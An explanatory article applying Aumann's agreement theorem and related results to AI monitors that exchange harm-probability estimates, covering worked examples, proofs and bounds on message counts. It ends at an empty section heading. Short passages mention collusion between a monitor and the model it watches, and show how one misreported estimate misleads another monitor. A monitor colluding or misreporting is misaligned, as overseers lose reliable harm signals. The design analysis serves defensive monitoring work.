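# Whether AI monitors that exchange probability estimates come to agree, and how many rounds it takes

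## What do the monitors exchange, and what did Aumann prove?

Aumann's agreement theorem concerns two agents who have different evidence on the same question. Robert Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if the two start with the same probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge (both know them, both know that both know them, and so on), then their current probabilities are equal. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis 1982) showed that agents can reach this agreement in finitely many steps by repeatedly announcing their probabilities and revising them. These economists were writing about people, but their results apply to any agents that meet the conditions, and AI developers now run many monitors that assign probabilities to what another system has done.

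A monitor is an AI system that reads another system's output and reports the probability that it is harmful or wrong. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) audited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish about such monitoring, and found that all three compare monitors that can read a model's chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes on the way to an answer) with monitors that cannot. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitors that saw the reasoning did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only the actions and final outputs. OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, so this advantage may not last, and there is some interest in combining monitors that look at different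 things.

Two monitors assess the same output of an AI agent that writes and runs code. The reasoning monitor has also read the agent's reasoning, and the log monitor has also read its tool logs, which record the commands that ran and the servers the agent contacted. The reasoning monitor reports a 20% probability that the output is harmful, and the log monitor reports 30%. Each then sees the other's estimate, but not the evidence behind it, and may revise its own. The estimate they should agree on can be far from 25%, the average of their first reports.

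### States, priors and partitions

Suppose that only three things matter: whether the reasoning contains a plan to contact an outside server, whether the log contains such a contact, and whether the output is harmful. There are then eight possible states of the world, a state being a full description of everything relevant to the question. The prior is the probability an agent gives each state before taking its evidence into account. Both monitors start from this one, with invented numbers:

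| Plan in the reasoning? | Contact in the log? | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 6% | 4% |
| No | No | 4% | 36% |
| Yes | Yes | 6% | 24% |
| Yes | No | 2% | 18% |

The harmful column adds up to 18%, the prior probability of harm. The top row is the worrying one because the agent contacted a server with no sign in its reasoning that it intended to.

The reasoning monitor can only distinguish "plan" states from "no plan" states, so its evidence sorts the eight states into two groups of four. This sorting is its information partition, and each group is a cell. The log monitor has a different partition, because its evidence sorts the same eight states by contact or no contact.

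A posterior is the probability an agent holds after conditioning on its cell. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) write it as the prior probability of the event and the cell together, divided by the prior probability of the cell. The reasoning monitor has found no plan, so its cell is the top two rows. These have a total weight of 50%, of which 10 points are harmful, so its posterior is 10/50, or 20%. The log monitor has found a contact, so its cell has a weight of 40%, of which 12 points are harmful, and its posterior is 12/40, or 30%. If each monitor had found the opposite, the reasoning monitor would have reported 16% and the log monitor 10%.

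Each monitor can therefore tell which cell the other's estimate came from. When the log monitor sees 20%, it can infer that the reasoning contained no plan, since a plan would have produced 16%. Only the top row remains, where 6 of the 10 points are harmful. The reasoning monitor arrives at the same row when it sees 30%. Both revise to 60%, twice the higher of their two reports, having exchanged only probabilities and none of the reasoning or log entries.

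A probability estimate does not always reveal the evidence behind it. Aumann ends with an example in which two people share a uniform prior over the bias of a coin and estimate the probability of heads on the next toss. Each makes one private toss, and one sees heads while the other sees tails. Their estimates are then 2/3 and 1/3. Once they exchange these, both know there was one head and one tail, so both move to 1/2. But if each can make several tosses and neither knows how many the other made, an estimate of 2/3 could come from one head in one toss or three heads in four. The listener cannot tell which, so although some revision is in order, the two may not reach the same estimate straight away.

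### Common knowledge

The theorem requires the posteriors to be "in the open", which means they must be common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the term with an example. Every student arrives in class knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may believe that nobody else knows. The fact is then only mutual knowledge. When one student says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

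Partitions reduce the infinite list of conditions for common knowledge to a finite check. An agent knows an event when every state in the agent's cell, the one containing the true state, belongs to that event. To find what two agents know in common, we start from the true state, add every state that shares a cell with it in either agent's partition, and repeat this for each added state until there is nothing left to add. Aaronson (2015), in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, describes this as zigzagging between the two partitions. The resulting set, M, is the smallest commonly known event, and any other event is common knowledge exactly when it contains M. The zigzag covers the whole infinite list because each step accounts for one more question of the form "what does the other agent think I might think possible?"

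Before any exchange in the two-monitor case, the zigzag starts in the top row. The reasoning monitor's partition adds the second row, the log monitor's adds the third, and the next step adds the fourth. M is then the whole table, so almost nothing is common knowledge. The log monitor's estimate of 30% is not common knowledge, because in two of the four rows the monitor would have reported 10%. After the exchange, M contains only the top row, where both monitors estimate 60%.

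### The theorem and its proof

Aumann proved that if two agents have the same prior, and it is common knowledge that one has posterior q₁ for an event H and the other has posterior q₂, then q₁ = q₂.

The proof takes an average over M. Write p for the common prior.

1. M consists of whole cells of the first agent's partition, C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ, which do not overlap.
2. Because the first agent's posterior is common knowledge, it has the same value q₁ in every one of these cells. So p(H and Cⱼ) = q₁ × p(Cⱼ) for each j.
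3. Adding these equations over all the cells gives p(H and M) = q₁ × p(M).
4. M also consists of whole cells of the second agent's partition, so the same steps give p(H and M) = q₂ × p(M).
5. Both q₁ and q₂ therefore equal p(H and M) / p(M).

If an agent's estimate is the same in every cell of M, it must equal its average over M. That average does not depend on how the agent divides M into cells, so both agents must have the same estimate.

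Aumann wrote that he published the observation "with some diffidence" because it is mathematically trivial once the framework is in place. But Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis recall that they came across the paper in the summer of 1977 and couldn't believe it, and that their adviser, Kenneth Arrow, couldn't either.

Common knowledge requires more than each person knowing the other's posterior, as Aumann shows with a four-state example. The states α, β, γ and δ are equally likely, the event is {α, δ}, and the true state is α. Ann can tell only whether the state is in {α, β} or {γ, δ}, and Bob can tell only whether it is δ. (The names are added for convenience.) Ann's posterior is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3. Ann knows Bob's posterior because it is 1/3 in both of the states she considers possible, and Bob knows Ann's because it is 1/2 in all four states. Their posteriors differ even though each knows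 the other's and neither has made a mistake. But Bob doesn't know that Ann knows his posterior, because he cannot rule out γ, and in γ she would be unable to tell whether it was 1/3 or 1. Two monitors could be in this position if each obtained the other's estimate, say from the same file, without confirmation that the other had read it.

The theorem does not require exact figures, which matters because monitors tend to report round numbers. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) covers the case where it is common knowledge only that each posterior lies within a certain range. The averaging argument still works. The average over M must fall inside both ranges, so the ranges must overlap. If it were common knowledge that one monitor's present figure was between 15% and 25% and the other's between 28% and 32%, at least one of the assumptions would have to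 be false. The paper also weakens the common knowledge assumption and finds that substantial disagreement remains impossible.

### What the theorem leaves open

Aumann proved that if the agents' posteriors are common knowledge, they are equal. The theorem does not cover how the posteriors become common knowledge. Aumann remarks that if two people tell each other their posteriors and trust each other, the posteriors are common knowledge. But after the monitors report 20% and 30%, it is common knowledge only that they held those figures before the exchange. Hearing the reports changes what each monitor knows, and so changes the figures. The theorem applies to the agents' current probabilities, which may still differ after a single exchange and not yet be common knowledge. Aumann did assert, at the end of the coin example, that the exchange will continue until the posteriors are equal, but the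 proof that it ends came in the 1982 paper.

The theorem also doesn't limit how long reaching agreement takes. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson began with the suspicion that the conversation might have to be so long that honest, rational agents could disagree for life because they ran out of time. This suspicion turned out to be mostly unfounded, but Aumann's proof neither supports nor refutes it.

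A developer would care most about whether the shared estimate is any good, and agreement alone doesn't show that it is. Aaronson points out that two agents that ignored their evidence and always answered 1/2 would agree before exchanging any messages. Even agents that use their evidence properly can settle on a poor estimate. *The Quantum Agreement Theorem* (2025) gives a small example in which both parties assign probability 1/2 in every state, and are commonly certain that they do, although pooling their information would give them a different answer. The pooled answer is also only as good as the prior. If the table above understates how often unplanned contacts are harmful, the monitors will agree on 60%, which will be too low.

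### The four assumptions

Aumann's proof and the exchange of estimates that is supposed to meet its conditions depend on four assumptions, any of which could fail for AI monitors.

The proof uses the common prior in its last step. With different priors p₁ and p₂, it shows only that q₁ is the average over M according to p₁ and q₂ is the average according to p₂, and these averages need not be equal. The standard defence of a common prior, due to John Harsanyi, is that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities, so every difference must come from a difference in information. Aumann conceded that his own theorem might count as evidence against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree heartily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a stronger objection, that the defence amounts to restating the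 assumption. It is a further question whether two language models have anything that could be called a shared prior.

The agents must also know each other's partitions. The log monitor could learn from "20%" only because it knew which evidence would have led the reasoning monitor to 20% and which to 16%. Aaronson observes that without this knowledge messages are useless, because the listener can't update on them. Aumann held that this assumption involves no loss of generality, because a full description of a state already includes what each agent gets to see in it. That is correct, but it requires more of the common prior. If the log monitor is unsure whether the reasoning monitor read the whole chain of thought or a summary, the states must cover both possibilities, and the two monitors must give them the same prior probabilities. Likewise, Aumann has to assume that the coin-tossers with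 an unknown number of tosses share a prior over that number.

Exact Bayesian updating is easy with eight states. If a state takes n bits to describe, there are 2ⁿ possible states, and Aaronson gives n = 10,000 as a case where the calculation is clearly too much to expect. Ten thousand bits is about 1,250 characters of plain text, less than a page, and a tool log can easily be longer. Each monitor must also calculate correctly and be able to rely on the other having done so. Otherwise, it can attribute a disagreement to the other's errors and keep its own estimate unchanged.

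The proof itself doesn't use the last assumption, truthful reporting. The assumption comes earlier, in Aumann's condition that the two people "trust each other", because an announcement reveals the speaker's posterior only if it is truthful. AI monitors may not meet this condition, since Davies and Bearman list collusion between a monitor and the model it watches among the documented ways monitoring can fail. In the two-monitor case, a small lie would be enough to mislead the log monitor. If the reasoning monitor held 20% but reported 16%, the log monitor would infer that the agent had planned the contact in its reasoning, move to the third row of the table, and lower its own estimate from 30% to 20%, even though the monitors' combined evidence supports 60%.

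## Why do repeated announcements end in agreement?

Aumann's theorem applies only once the agents' current probabilities are common knowledge, which a single exchange may not achieve. In the standard protocol, which Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis studied, one agent announces its posterior, the other updates on that figure and announces its own, and they continue in turns. Each announcement is a message, and a round is one message from every monitor. The process always ends in agreement if both information partitions are finite, even if the agents base their shared posterior on quite different evidence.

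### What a listener does with a number

In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis give the update as a formula. Write Q(ω) for the listener's cell when the true state is ω, and p(ω) for the probability that the speaker would announce in that state. After the announcement, the listener's cell becomes

Q′(ω) = Q(ω) ∩ {ω′ : p(ω′) = p(ω)}.

For each state it still considers possible, the listener works out what probability the speaker would have announced, and discards the state if that probability differs from the one actually announced. It then calculates the probability of harm among the states that remain. The listener uses the announcement only as evidence of what the speaker has seen, so its own estimate does not necessarily move towards the speaker's.

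If the reasoning monitor and the log monitor from the earlier case take turns, the reasoning monitor first announces 20%. The log monitor then replies with 60%, without mentioning the 30% it started with, and the reasoning monitor moves to 60% too.

No averaging rule could produce this result, because an average of 20% and 30% always lies between them. The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a model in which people repeatedly replace their estimates with weighted averages of one another's. *Expectations, Networks, and Conventions* (2020) contrasts this with how Bayesian agents draw inferences from each other's beliefs, which it calls "a very different updating process".

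### Nine scenarios

The next example takes longer to settle. There are nine equally likely scenarios, and the output is harmful in scenarios 3 and 4 only. Monitor 1 can tell whether the scenario is in {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} or {7, 8, 9}. Monitor 2 can tell whether it is in {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} or {9}. The numbers come from Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, a set of lecture notes in which the agents are two people. In this table, monitor 1 knows the row and monitor 2 knows the column:

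| | Monitor 2: {1, 2, 3, 4} | Monitor 2: {5, 6, 7, 8} | Monitor 2: {9} |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Monitor 1: {1, 2, 3}** | 1, 2, 3 | – | – |
| **Monitor 1: {4, 5, 6}** | 4 | 5, 6 | – |
| **Monitor 1: {7, 8, 9}** | – | 7, 8 | 9 |

The true scenario is 1, so the output is harmless. Monitor 1 speaks first.

1. Monitor 1 announces 1/3, because one of the three scenarios in its row is harmful. It would also have announced 1/3 in the middle row, but 0 in the bottom row. The message rules out 7, 8 and 9. Monitor 2 already knew that none of these was the true scenario, so its estimate stays at 1/2.
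2. Monitor 2 announces 1/2, because two of the four scenarios in its column are harmful. In the middle column it would have had only 5 and 6 left, and would have announced 0. The message rules out 5 and 6. Monitor 1 already knew this too, and stays at 1/3.
3. Monitor 1 announces 1/3 again. In the middle row, the previous message would have left it with scenario 4 alone, and it would have announced 1. The repeated 1/3 therefore rules out 4. This is news to monitor 2, which now has only 1, 2 and 3 left and lowers its estimate from 1/2 to 1/3.
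4. Monitor 2 announces 1/3. It would have done so in any of the three remaining scenarios, so the message rules out nothing. Both monitors' cells are now {1, 2, 3}, and their estimates are common knowledge.

Monitor 2 moved from 1/2 to monitor 1's estimate of 1/3, which never changed, and neither monitor announced the midpoint, 5/12. The first two messages changed neither monitor's estimate, but monitor 2 could not have learned anything from the third without them. In scenario 4, monitor 1 would have become certain of harm only after hearing "1/2", so its failure to announce 1 could count as evidence only after that message.

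To follow this, monitor 2 must track what monitor 1 would have learned in scenarios that did not occur. Message 2 splits monitor 1's middle row into {4} and {5, 6}, even though monitor 1 knows it is in the top row. Crescenzi (2021), in *Learning to agree over large state spaces*, credits Sonia Weyers with the point that fully rational agents revise their whole partition after a message, not only the cell they are in.

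Timing affects the number of messages. In Liang's version, both agents announce at once, so they say 1/3 and 1/2 in each of the first two rounds and both say 1/3 in the third. Taking turns takes one round fewer because monitor 2 hears the repeated 1/3 before it has to speak again. If monitor 2 had gone first, three messages would have been enough: 1/2, 1/3, 1/3.

A monitor must also take its turn when its estimate hasn't changed. Polemarchakis (2016), in *Rational Dialogs*, interprets silence as a repetition of the speaker's last estimate, but adds that the rounds must remain distinct. If software dropped unchanged estimates and kept no record of the turn, monitor 2 would never receive the message that changes its estimate.

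The listener's new estimate, averaged over the scenarios still possible after an announcement, equals the number announced. After monitor 1 announces 1/3 in its first message, six scenarios remain. Monitor 2 would reply 1/2 in four of them and 0 in the other two, which averages to 1/3. Aaronson, who takes this result from the economist Robin Hanson, points out that human conversation is very different. If Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5% and Alice tells him she puts it at 90%, Aaronson says she should expect his new estimate to be 90% on average, even though she might think it reasonable for him to go up to only 10% or 15%.

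Aaronson slightly overstates this by presenting it as the speaker's own expectation. Monitor 1 has information it hasn't announced, and in scenario 1 that information guarantees that the reply will be 1/2. The speaker's expectation of the reply is sure to match its estimate only if the announcement reveals the speaker's whole cell.

### Why the exchange must end

The general proof has four steps.

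1. A message can split a listener's cells but never merge them, because agents do not forget. Messages reveal only which rows and columns of the table are still possible, so no cell can become smaller than a single entry of the table. With finitely many rows and columns, the splitting must stop.
2. Once it has stopped, each monitor can predict what the other will announce. If the speaker's number still varied within one of the listener's cells, hearing it would split that cell.
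3. Let q₁ be the number that monitor 1 now announces, and take the set of all states in which it would announce q₁. This set consists of whole cells of monitor 1's partition, because monitor 1's estimate depends only on its own cell. By step 2 it also consists of whole cells of monitor 2's partition. The zigzag that defines common knowledge therefore never leaves the set, so q₁ is common knowledge. The same reasoning applies to monitor 2's number, q₂.
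4. By Aumann's theorem, q₁ = q₂.

In Crescenzi's version of the central idea, if two agents would announce different things in some state, at least one of them can still learn from the other.

Liang gives the 1982 bound as fewer than n₁ + n₂ steps, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cells in the two partitions. The table shows where such a bound comes from. Each message removes whole rows or whole columns from the set of possibilities that both monitors know to be open. Suppose that, after the first message, monitor 1 makes an announcement that removes no rows. Then the probability in every remaining row is the one monitor 1 just announced, and the probability in every remaining column is the one monitor 2 announced just before. Both must equal the average over all the remaining possibilities, so the two announcements are the same and the exchange is over. Until then, every message except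 perhaps the first must remove at least one row or column, and only n₁ − 1 rows and n₂ − 1 columns can be removed. With three cells each, the monitors must agree in fewer than six steps. They took four messages, including the one that confirmed the agreement.

Polemarchakis uses this argument to show that, when the agents take turns, the number of rounds is at most the number of cells in the first speaker's partition. In the example, this limit is three rounds, and the agents took two.

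These bounds are useful only when there are few cells. A monitor that reads a log of n bits can have up to 2ⁿ cells, so the proof guarantees that the exchange ends, but not that it ends in a practical amount of time. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) notes that the 1982 result depends on the size of the state space, whereas Aaronson's later bound, which allows a small gap between the estimates to remain, does not.

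### What the proof does not settle

The proof shows that the estimates converge, but it puts almost no limits on what the agents announce along the way. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that nearly any finite list of probabilities, announced in turn, could start a conversation between two perfect Bayesians. In one of their examples, four announcements in a row are 1/4, and then both agents announce 3/4. Two matching estimates therefore do not prove that the exchange is over.

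The construction builds the conversation backwards from the final figure. To put an extra "1/4" at the front of an existing conversation, it adds one harmful and one harmless state to each of the first speaker's cells, weighted so that the speaker would announce 1/4 whatever it had seen. The other agent can recognise the added states and would reply to them with 0 or 1. Any other reply rules out those states, and the original conversation follows.

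The only exception is that if an agent announces 0 or 1, the other must agree at once, because the event has the same outcome in every state consistent with that announcement. A monitor that receives "100%" and replies "70%" has broken the rules, or doesn't believe that the other monitor is following them. In other cases, someone who reads a transcript of two monitors' estimates without knowing their prior or their partitions can't conclude from erratic numbers alone that they are updating badly.

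The final figure can also depend on who speaks first. Polemarchakis gives an example with six equally likely combinations of evidence. With one of his numbers filled in, the probabilities of harm are:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| **Row 2** | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Suppose the true state is the top-left cell. If monitor 1, which knows the row, goes first, it announces 1/3. It would have announced 50% in row 2, so monitor 2 now knows both the row and the column, and announces 100%. If monitor 2 goes first, it announces 50%, which rules out only column 3. Monitor 1 would then announce 50% in either row, so monitor 2 learns nothing from the reply and the exchange ends at 50%, even though their combined evidence shows that harm is certain. The order a developer chooses therefore determines whether both monitors end at 100% or at 50% in this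 case.

### Infinitely many states

With infinitely many cells, the splitting may go on forever, so the proof fails at its first step. Nielsen (1984), in *Common knowledge, communication, and convergence of beliefs*, extended the result to uncountably many states. The argument for this case uses the fact that an agent's successive posteriors form a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value always equals its present value. For example, just before message 3, monitor 2 gives a probability of 3/4 to hearing "1/3", which would change its estimate to 1/3, and a probability of 1/4 to hearing "1", which would change its estimate to 1. The weighted average is 1/2, which must match its current estimate because otherwise monitor 2 should already have changed that estimate.

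A martingale that stays between 0 and 1 cannot keep making large changes. The expected squares of its changes sum to at most 1/4 over the whole conversation, which is the largest variance a yes-or-no event can have. The martingale convergence theorem also guarantees that the estimates approach a limit with probability 1.

The two limits must also be equal. Each monitor receives all of the other's announcements, so it can compute the other's limit as well as its own. Take all the states in which monitor 1's limit is x and monitor 2's is y. Averaged over this set, monitor 1's limit is x and monitor 2's is y. Each monitor's information determines whether the true state is in the set, so both averages equal the probability of harm within the set, and x = y. (If the set has probability zero, the same argument can be made with conditional expectations.) This is Aumann's averaging argument again,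 but the conclusion is weaker than in the finite case, because the estimates become arbitrarily close but may never be exactly equal after any finite number of messages.

Even an infinite conversation may be too short if the messages carry less information than probabilities do. In an example from Crescenzi, Ann, Bob and Carol each have partial information about a whole number, and can say only "I know it is k" or "I don't know". The number is 4. After an infinite sequence of "I don't know"s, none of them knows the number. After a second infinite sequence, Carol can work it out. She tells Bob, and Bob tells Ann. Crescenzi acknowledges that such a long conversation may sound fanciful and says that practicality is not the aim.

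The infinite case probably matters little for AI monitors. Aaronson assumes finitely many states because he doubts that any physically realistic agent could have infinitely many possible experiences, and a language model can read only a limited amount of text.

### Three or more monitors

Suppose a developer adds an output monitor, which reads only the finished code. If all three monitors post their estimates where the others can see them, the finite proof still works with little change. The outcome is less obvious when each monitor receives estimates from only some of the others. Rohit Parikh and Paul Krasucki studied this case in 1990, using agents that send messages privately along the links of a network.

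As Aaronson states their result, the agents agree after finitely many messages if the network meets two conditions. It must be strongly connected, meaning that information can travel from any agent to any other by following the links in their permitted direction. The agents must also keep sending messages over every link. The network can be a one-way ring, in which the reasoning monitor reports to the log monitor, the log monitor to the output monitor, and the output monitor back to the reasoning monitor.

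Suppose the messages in a ring of three monitors have stopped splitting any cells. Each listener can then predict the speaker's estimate and also has its own evidence. If the speaker's estimate is 1/3 across some set of states, the listener's estimates across that set must average 1/3. They may vary around that average, and any variation makes their mean square larger than the speaker's. So the mean square over all states can never fall from speaker to listener, and it stays the same only if the two always have the same estimate. Because the ring leads back to the first monitor, the mean square can't have risen at any step, so all three estimates are equal. In a strongly connected network, any two monitors lie on some closed route, so the same argument applies to them.

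Agreement isn't guaranteed if the chain of reports doesn't loop back to the first monitor. If the reasoning monitor reports to the log monitor but gets no report back, the log monitor will reach 60% while the reasoning monitor stays at 20%. Many monitoring systems may well have this shape, with monitors that use little compute passing their scores to one that uses more. The last monitor's estimate may draw on a lot of information, but the theorem doesn't imply that the others will agree with it.

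Agents can also come to agree without exchanging probabilities, a generalisation that Crescenzi traces to work by Michael Bacharach and Jonathan Cave in the 1980s. The result requires that agents with the same information send the same message, and that the messages obey the sure-thing principle. Suppose A and B are sets of states that don't overlap. If an agent would send the same message on learning that the state is in A as on learning that it is in B, it must also send that message on learning only that the state is in A or B. A flag that goes up whenever the probability of harm exceeds 50% meets this requirement, because if the probability is above 50% in each of the two sets, it is also above 50% in the two combined. Monitors that exchange only flags can therefore come to agree on whether the flag should be up, though not necessarily on the probability of harm.

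For messages of this general kind, Crescenzi adds the condition that communication must be reciprocal, meaning that an agent that reports to another also gets a report back. One of Parikh and Krasucki's examples shows that agents may never reach a consensus without this condition. With it, n agents reach a consensus in at most n × |X| stages, where |X| is the finite number of states and every link carries one message per stage. The network conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. For example, a monitor that has all the others' evidence can produce a consensus by sending everyone a single message.

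All of these results assume that every agent knows who reports to whom and when, and that messages always arrive. The listener has to know what the speaker had already heard to interpret the speaker's estimate. If a monitor is unsure whether the log monitor has heard from the output monitor yet, the states must include the possible histories of communication as well as the possible evidence. Lost messages are a more serious problem. Koessler (2001) shows in *Common Knowledge and Consensus with Noisy Communication* that if communication is private and noisy, nothing can become common knowledge that wasn't already. Under some assumptions the agents still reach a consensus, but the proof can't rely on Aumann's theorem.

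Researchers disagree somewhat about what private messages achieve, even when they all arrive. Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2011), in *From Agreement to Asymptotic Learning*, credit Parikh and Krasucki with showing that if agents on a strongly connected network keep revealing their posteriors to their neighbours, those posteriors will almost surely become common knowledge. But Tsakas and Voorneveld, in *Efficient communication, common knowledge, and consensus*, find that when agents communicate in pairs, a protocol that earlier work had considered fair may not make their signals common knowledge. They fix this by having each agent add to its own message the most recent signal it knows of from everyone. Mossel, Sly and Tamuz mention a simpler option, due to Richard McKelvey and Talbot Page, in which the agents repeatedly hear a public announcement of certain statistics of everyone's posteriors. A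 developer who controls all the monitors could use either method, or have them write every estimate to a log they all read.

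## How many messages does agreement take?

The number of steps needed for exact agreement is limited only by the agents' information partitions. In 1982, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed how to construct, for any whole number n, a case in which two agents repeat the same conflicting probabilities for n − 1 steps and only then agree. Approximate agreement can take far fewer messages. Aaronson proved that the number depends only on how close the estimates must be and how often they must be that close, regardless of how much evidence the agents have.

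### A standoff that ends without warning

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis give a worked example of such a standoff in *Rational Dialogues*. In the table below, monitor 1 knows the row and monitor 2 knows the column. The numbers are the states' weights in the common prior, scaled to whole numbers that add up to 3,280. The true state is the harmful one in the top-left corner.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
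|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 27 harmful, 9 harmless | – | – | – | – |
| **Row 2** | – | 27 harmful | 9 harmless | – | – |
| **Row 3** | 72 harmless | 216 harmful | – | – | – |
| **Row 4** | – | – | 3 harmful | – | 1 harmless |
| **Row 5** | – | 729 harmless | – | 2,187 harmful | – |

Monitor 1 announces 75%, as it would in any row. Monitor 2 announces 25%, which rules out columns 4 and 5, where it would have announced 100% or 0%. Without those columns, row 4 contains only harm and row 5 contains none, so monitor 1 rules out both rows by repeating 75%. Column 2 now contains only harm and column 3 contains none, so monitor 2 rules them out by repeating 25%. Monitor 1 then rules out row 3 by announcing 75% a third time. Only the top-left corner remains, so monitor 2 moves to 75%.

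Until the two monitors agreed, their messages were 75%, 25%, 75%, 25%, 75%. Monitors that keep repeating different figures may therefore be one message away from agreement, and software that ends an exchange after a round without changes would have stopped this one too early.

Long standoffs are possible but unlikely. In two thirds of cases drawn from this prior, monitor 2 would have announced 100% or 0% straight away. The conversation above happens only in the top-left corner, which has about 1% of the weight. Any long standoff between 75% and 25% must also be unlikely. After one monitor announces 75%, the other's next estimate must average 75% over the states still possible. Since no estimate can exceed 100%, the next estimate can be 25% in at most a third of those states. By the same calculation, 30% can follow 20% in at most 2/3 of the remaining states, and 20% can follow 30% in at most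 7/8. Two ideal monitors would therefore repeat 20% and 30% for ten rounds in at most about 0.5% of cases. If a developer saw this often, the monitors would probably not be updating as the theorem assumes.

The 1982 paper also shows that agreement is slow only when different pieces of evidence lead to exactly the same estimate. For almost every prior this doesn't happen, so the first announcement reveals the speaker's cell. *Review We Can't Disagree Forever*, a LessWrong post, illustrates this with dice. Two people each roll a die in private and estimate the probability that the results match. With fair dice, they both say 1/6 whatever they roll, and learn nothing from each other. If the dice are slightly biased, with probabilities for the six faces running from 16.4% to 17.0%, each estimate reveals the roll, but only if they report the decimals. Monitors that round to whole percentages would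 report 17% for most of the faces, so the slow cases may matter more for them than the mathematics suggests.

### A limit that does not depend on the evidence

Aaronson uses a weaker standard than exact agreement. Two agents (ε, δ)-agree if their estimates differ by more than ε with probability at most δ. For example, if ε = δ = 0.1, their estimates must be within 10 percentage points of each other in at least 90% of cases. He proved that the standard protocol reaches (ε, δ)-agreement after at most 1/(δε²) messages.

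The proof tracks the mean square of a monitor's estimate through the conversation. This is the square of the estimate in each state, averaged over the common prior, and it rises as the monitor learns more.

1. Suppose the speaker announces a, and the listener's new estimate is b. By Hanson's result, b averages a over all the states in which the speaker would have announced a.
2. The average of a × b over all states is therefore the same as the average of a². Expanding (b − a)² then shows that the listener's mean square is higher than the speaker's by exactly the average of (b − a)².
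3. If the two estimates still differ by more than ε with probability greater than δ, the average of (b − a)² is more than δε².
4. The listener speaks next, so the next increase starts from its mean square. Every message that leaves the monitors in disagreement adds more than δε² to the total.
5. Estimates lie between 0 and 1, so the mean square can't exceed 1. There can be fewer than 1/(δε²) such messages.

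We can check step 2 with the reasoning monitor and the log monitor. Before the exchange, the reasoning monitor's estimate is 20% in half of all cases and 16% in the other half, so the mean square of its estimates is 0.0328. After the reasoning monitor reports its estimate, the log monitor can identify which of the table's four rows applies. The log monitor's estimates in those rows are 60%, 10%, 20% and 10%, and their mean square over all cases is 0.0540. The difference, 0.0212, equals the average squared gap between the two monitors' estimates at that point.

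Aaronson also gives a more intuitive version. While the agents disagree by about ε, an agent's estimate moves like a random walk with steps of about that size. The estimate must stay between 0 and 1, and a walk with steps of ε takes about 1/ε² steps to reach one of those limits.

The limits for some other targets are:

| Allowed gap ε | Allowed chance of a larger gap δ | Messages, at most | Rounds for two monitors |
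|---|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 25% | 64 | 32 |
| 20 points | 10% | 250 | 125 |
| 10 points | 10% | 1,000 | 500 |
| 5 points | 5% | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| 10 points | 1% | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 point | 1% | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |

The first row uses the standard from Aaronson's argument that we should care about approximate agreement. He says the world would be a remarkably different place if any two people could talk for an hour about sea-level rise and end up within 25 points of each other three times out of four. Halving the gap quadruples the limit, and halving the chance of failure doubles it.

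Five hundred rounds for every output would be impractical for most monitoring systems, but this is a worst case, and it is surprising that a fixed limit exists regardless of the size of the logs. If the two agents each held n bits of evidence and had to estimate a typical function of all 2n bits to within 0.1, they would need to exchange about n bits. For exact agreement, they may need to exchange all 2n. Approximate agreement can take far less communication because the agents' estimates have to be close only to each other, not to the answer their combined evidence supports.

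The probability δ is measured over the common prior. As Aaronson puts it, both agents enter the conversation expecting to agree within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem doesn't guarantee agreement in cases the prior treats as very unlikely, even if those are the cases the agents actually meet. He conjectures that agreeing within ε in every state would sometimes take a number of bits proportional to n.

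The common prior also keeps the limit from depending on the size of the problem. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) studies agents that start from different priors. For two agents and one question, its limit is of order D + 1/(ε²δ²), where D is the number of possible states. D grows exponentially with the length of a log, so this limit is too large to be useful for monitors that read anything long.

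### Shorter messages

An exact probability can have infinitely many digits, so even a small number of messages could contain a lot of data. Aaronson rules this out with a version in which each message is 2 bits long. An imaginary observer, Charlie, has the same prior as the monitors and hears every message but has no evidence of his own, so both monitors can work out his estimate. On its turn, a monitor sends "high" if its own estimate is more than ε/4 above Charlie's, "low" if it is more than ε/4 below, and "medium" otherwise.

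The number of messages is still of order 1/(δε²). Any message other than "medium" moves Charlie's estimate by more than ε/4, which raises the mean square of his estimates. If Charlie is close to the speaker but far from the listener, the listener's next message will move him unless the gap closes first, which requires somebody's estimate to change. The proof gives a bound of 3,072/(δε²) messages, or about three million for ε = δ = 0.1. Aaronson notes that he did not try to reduce the constant.

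In a third version, which is closer to what real monitors might do, each agent rounds its estimate and adds a little random noise before reporting it. With ε at 10 points, the reported figure is always within half a point of the real one, and the limit only doubles, to 2/(δε²), or 2,000 messages. Small inaccuracies in reports therefore don't prevent agreement if both monitors know how they arise and allow for them. Aaronson introduced the noise so that agents with limited computing power could imitate perfect Bayesians. The computation required doesn't depend on n, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), an expression with a value of a billion when ε = δ = 0.1, and he accepts that the procedure isn't practical.

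### More than two monitors

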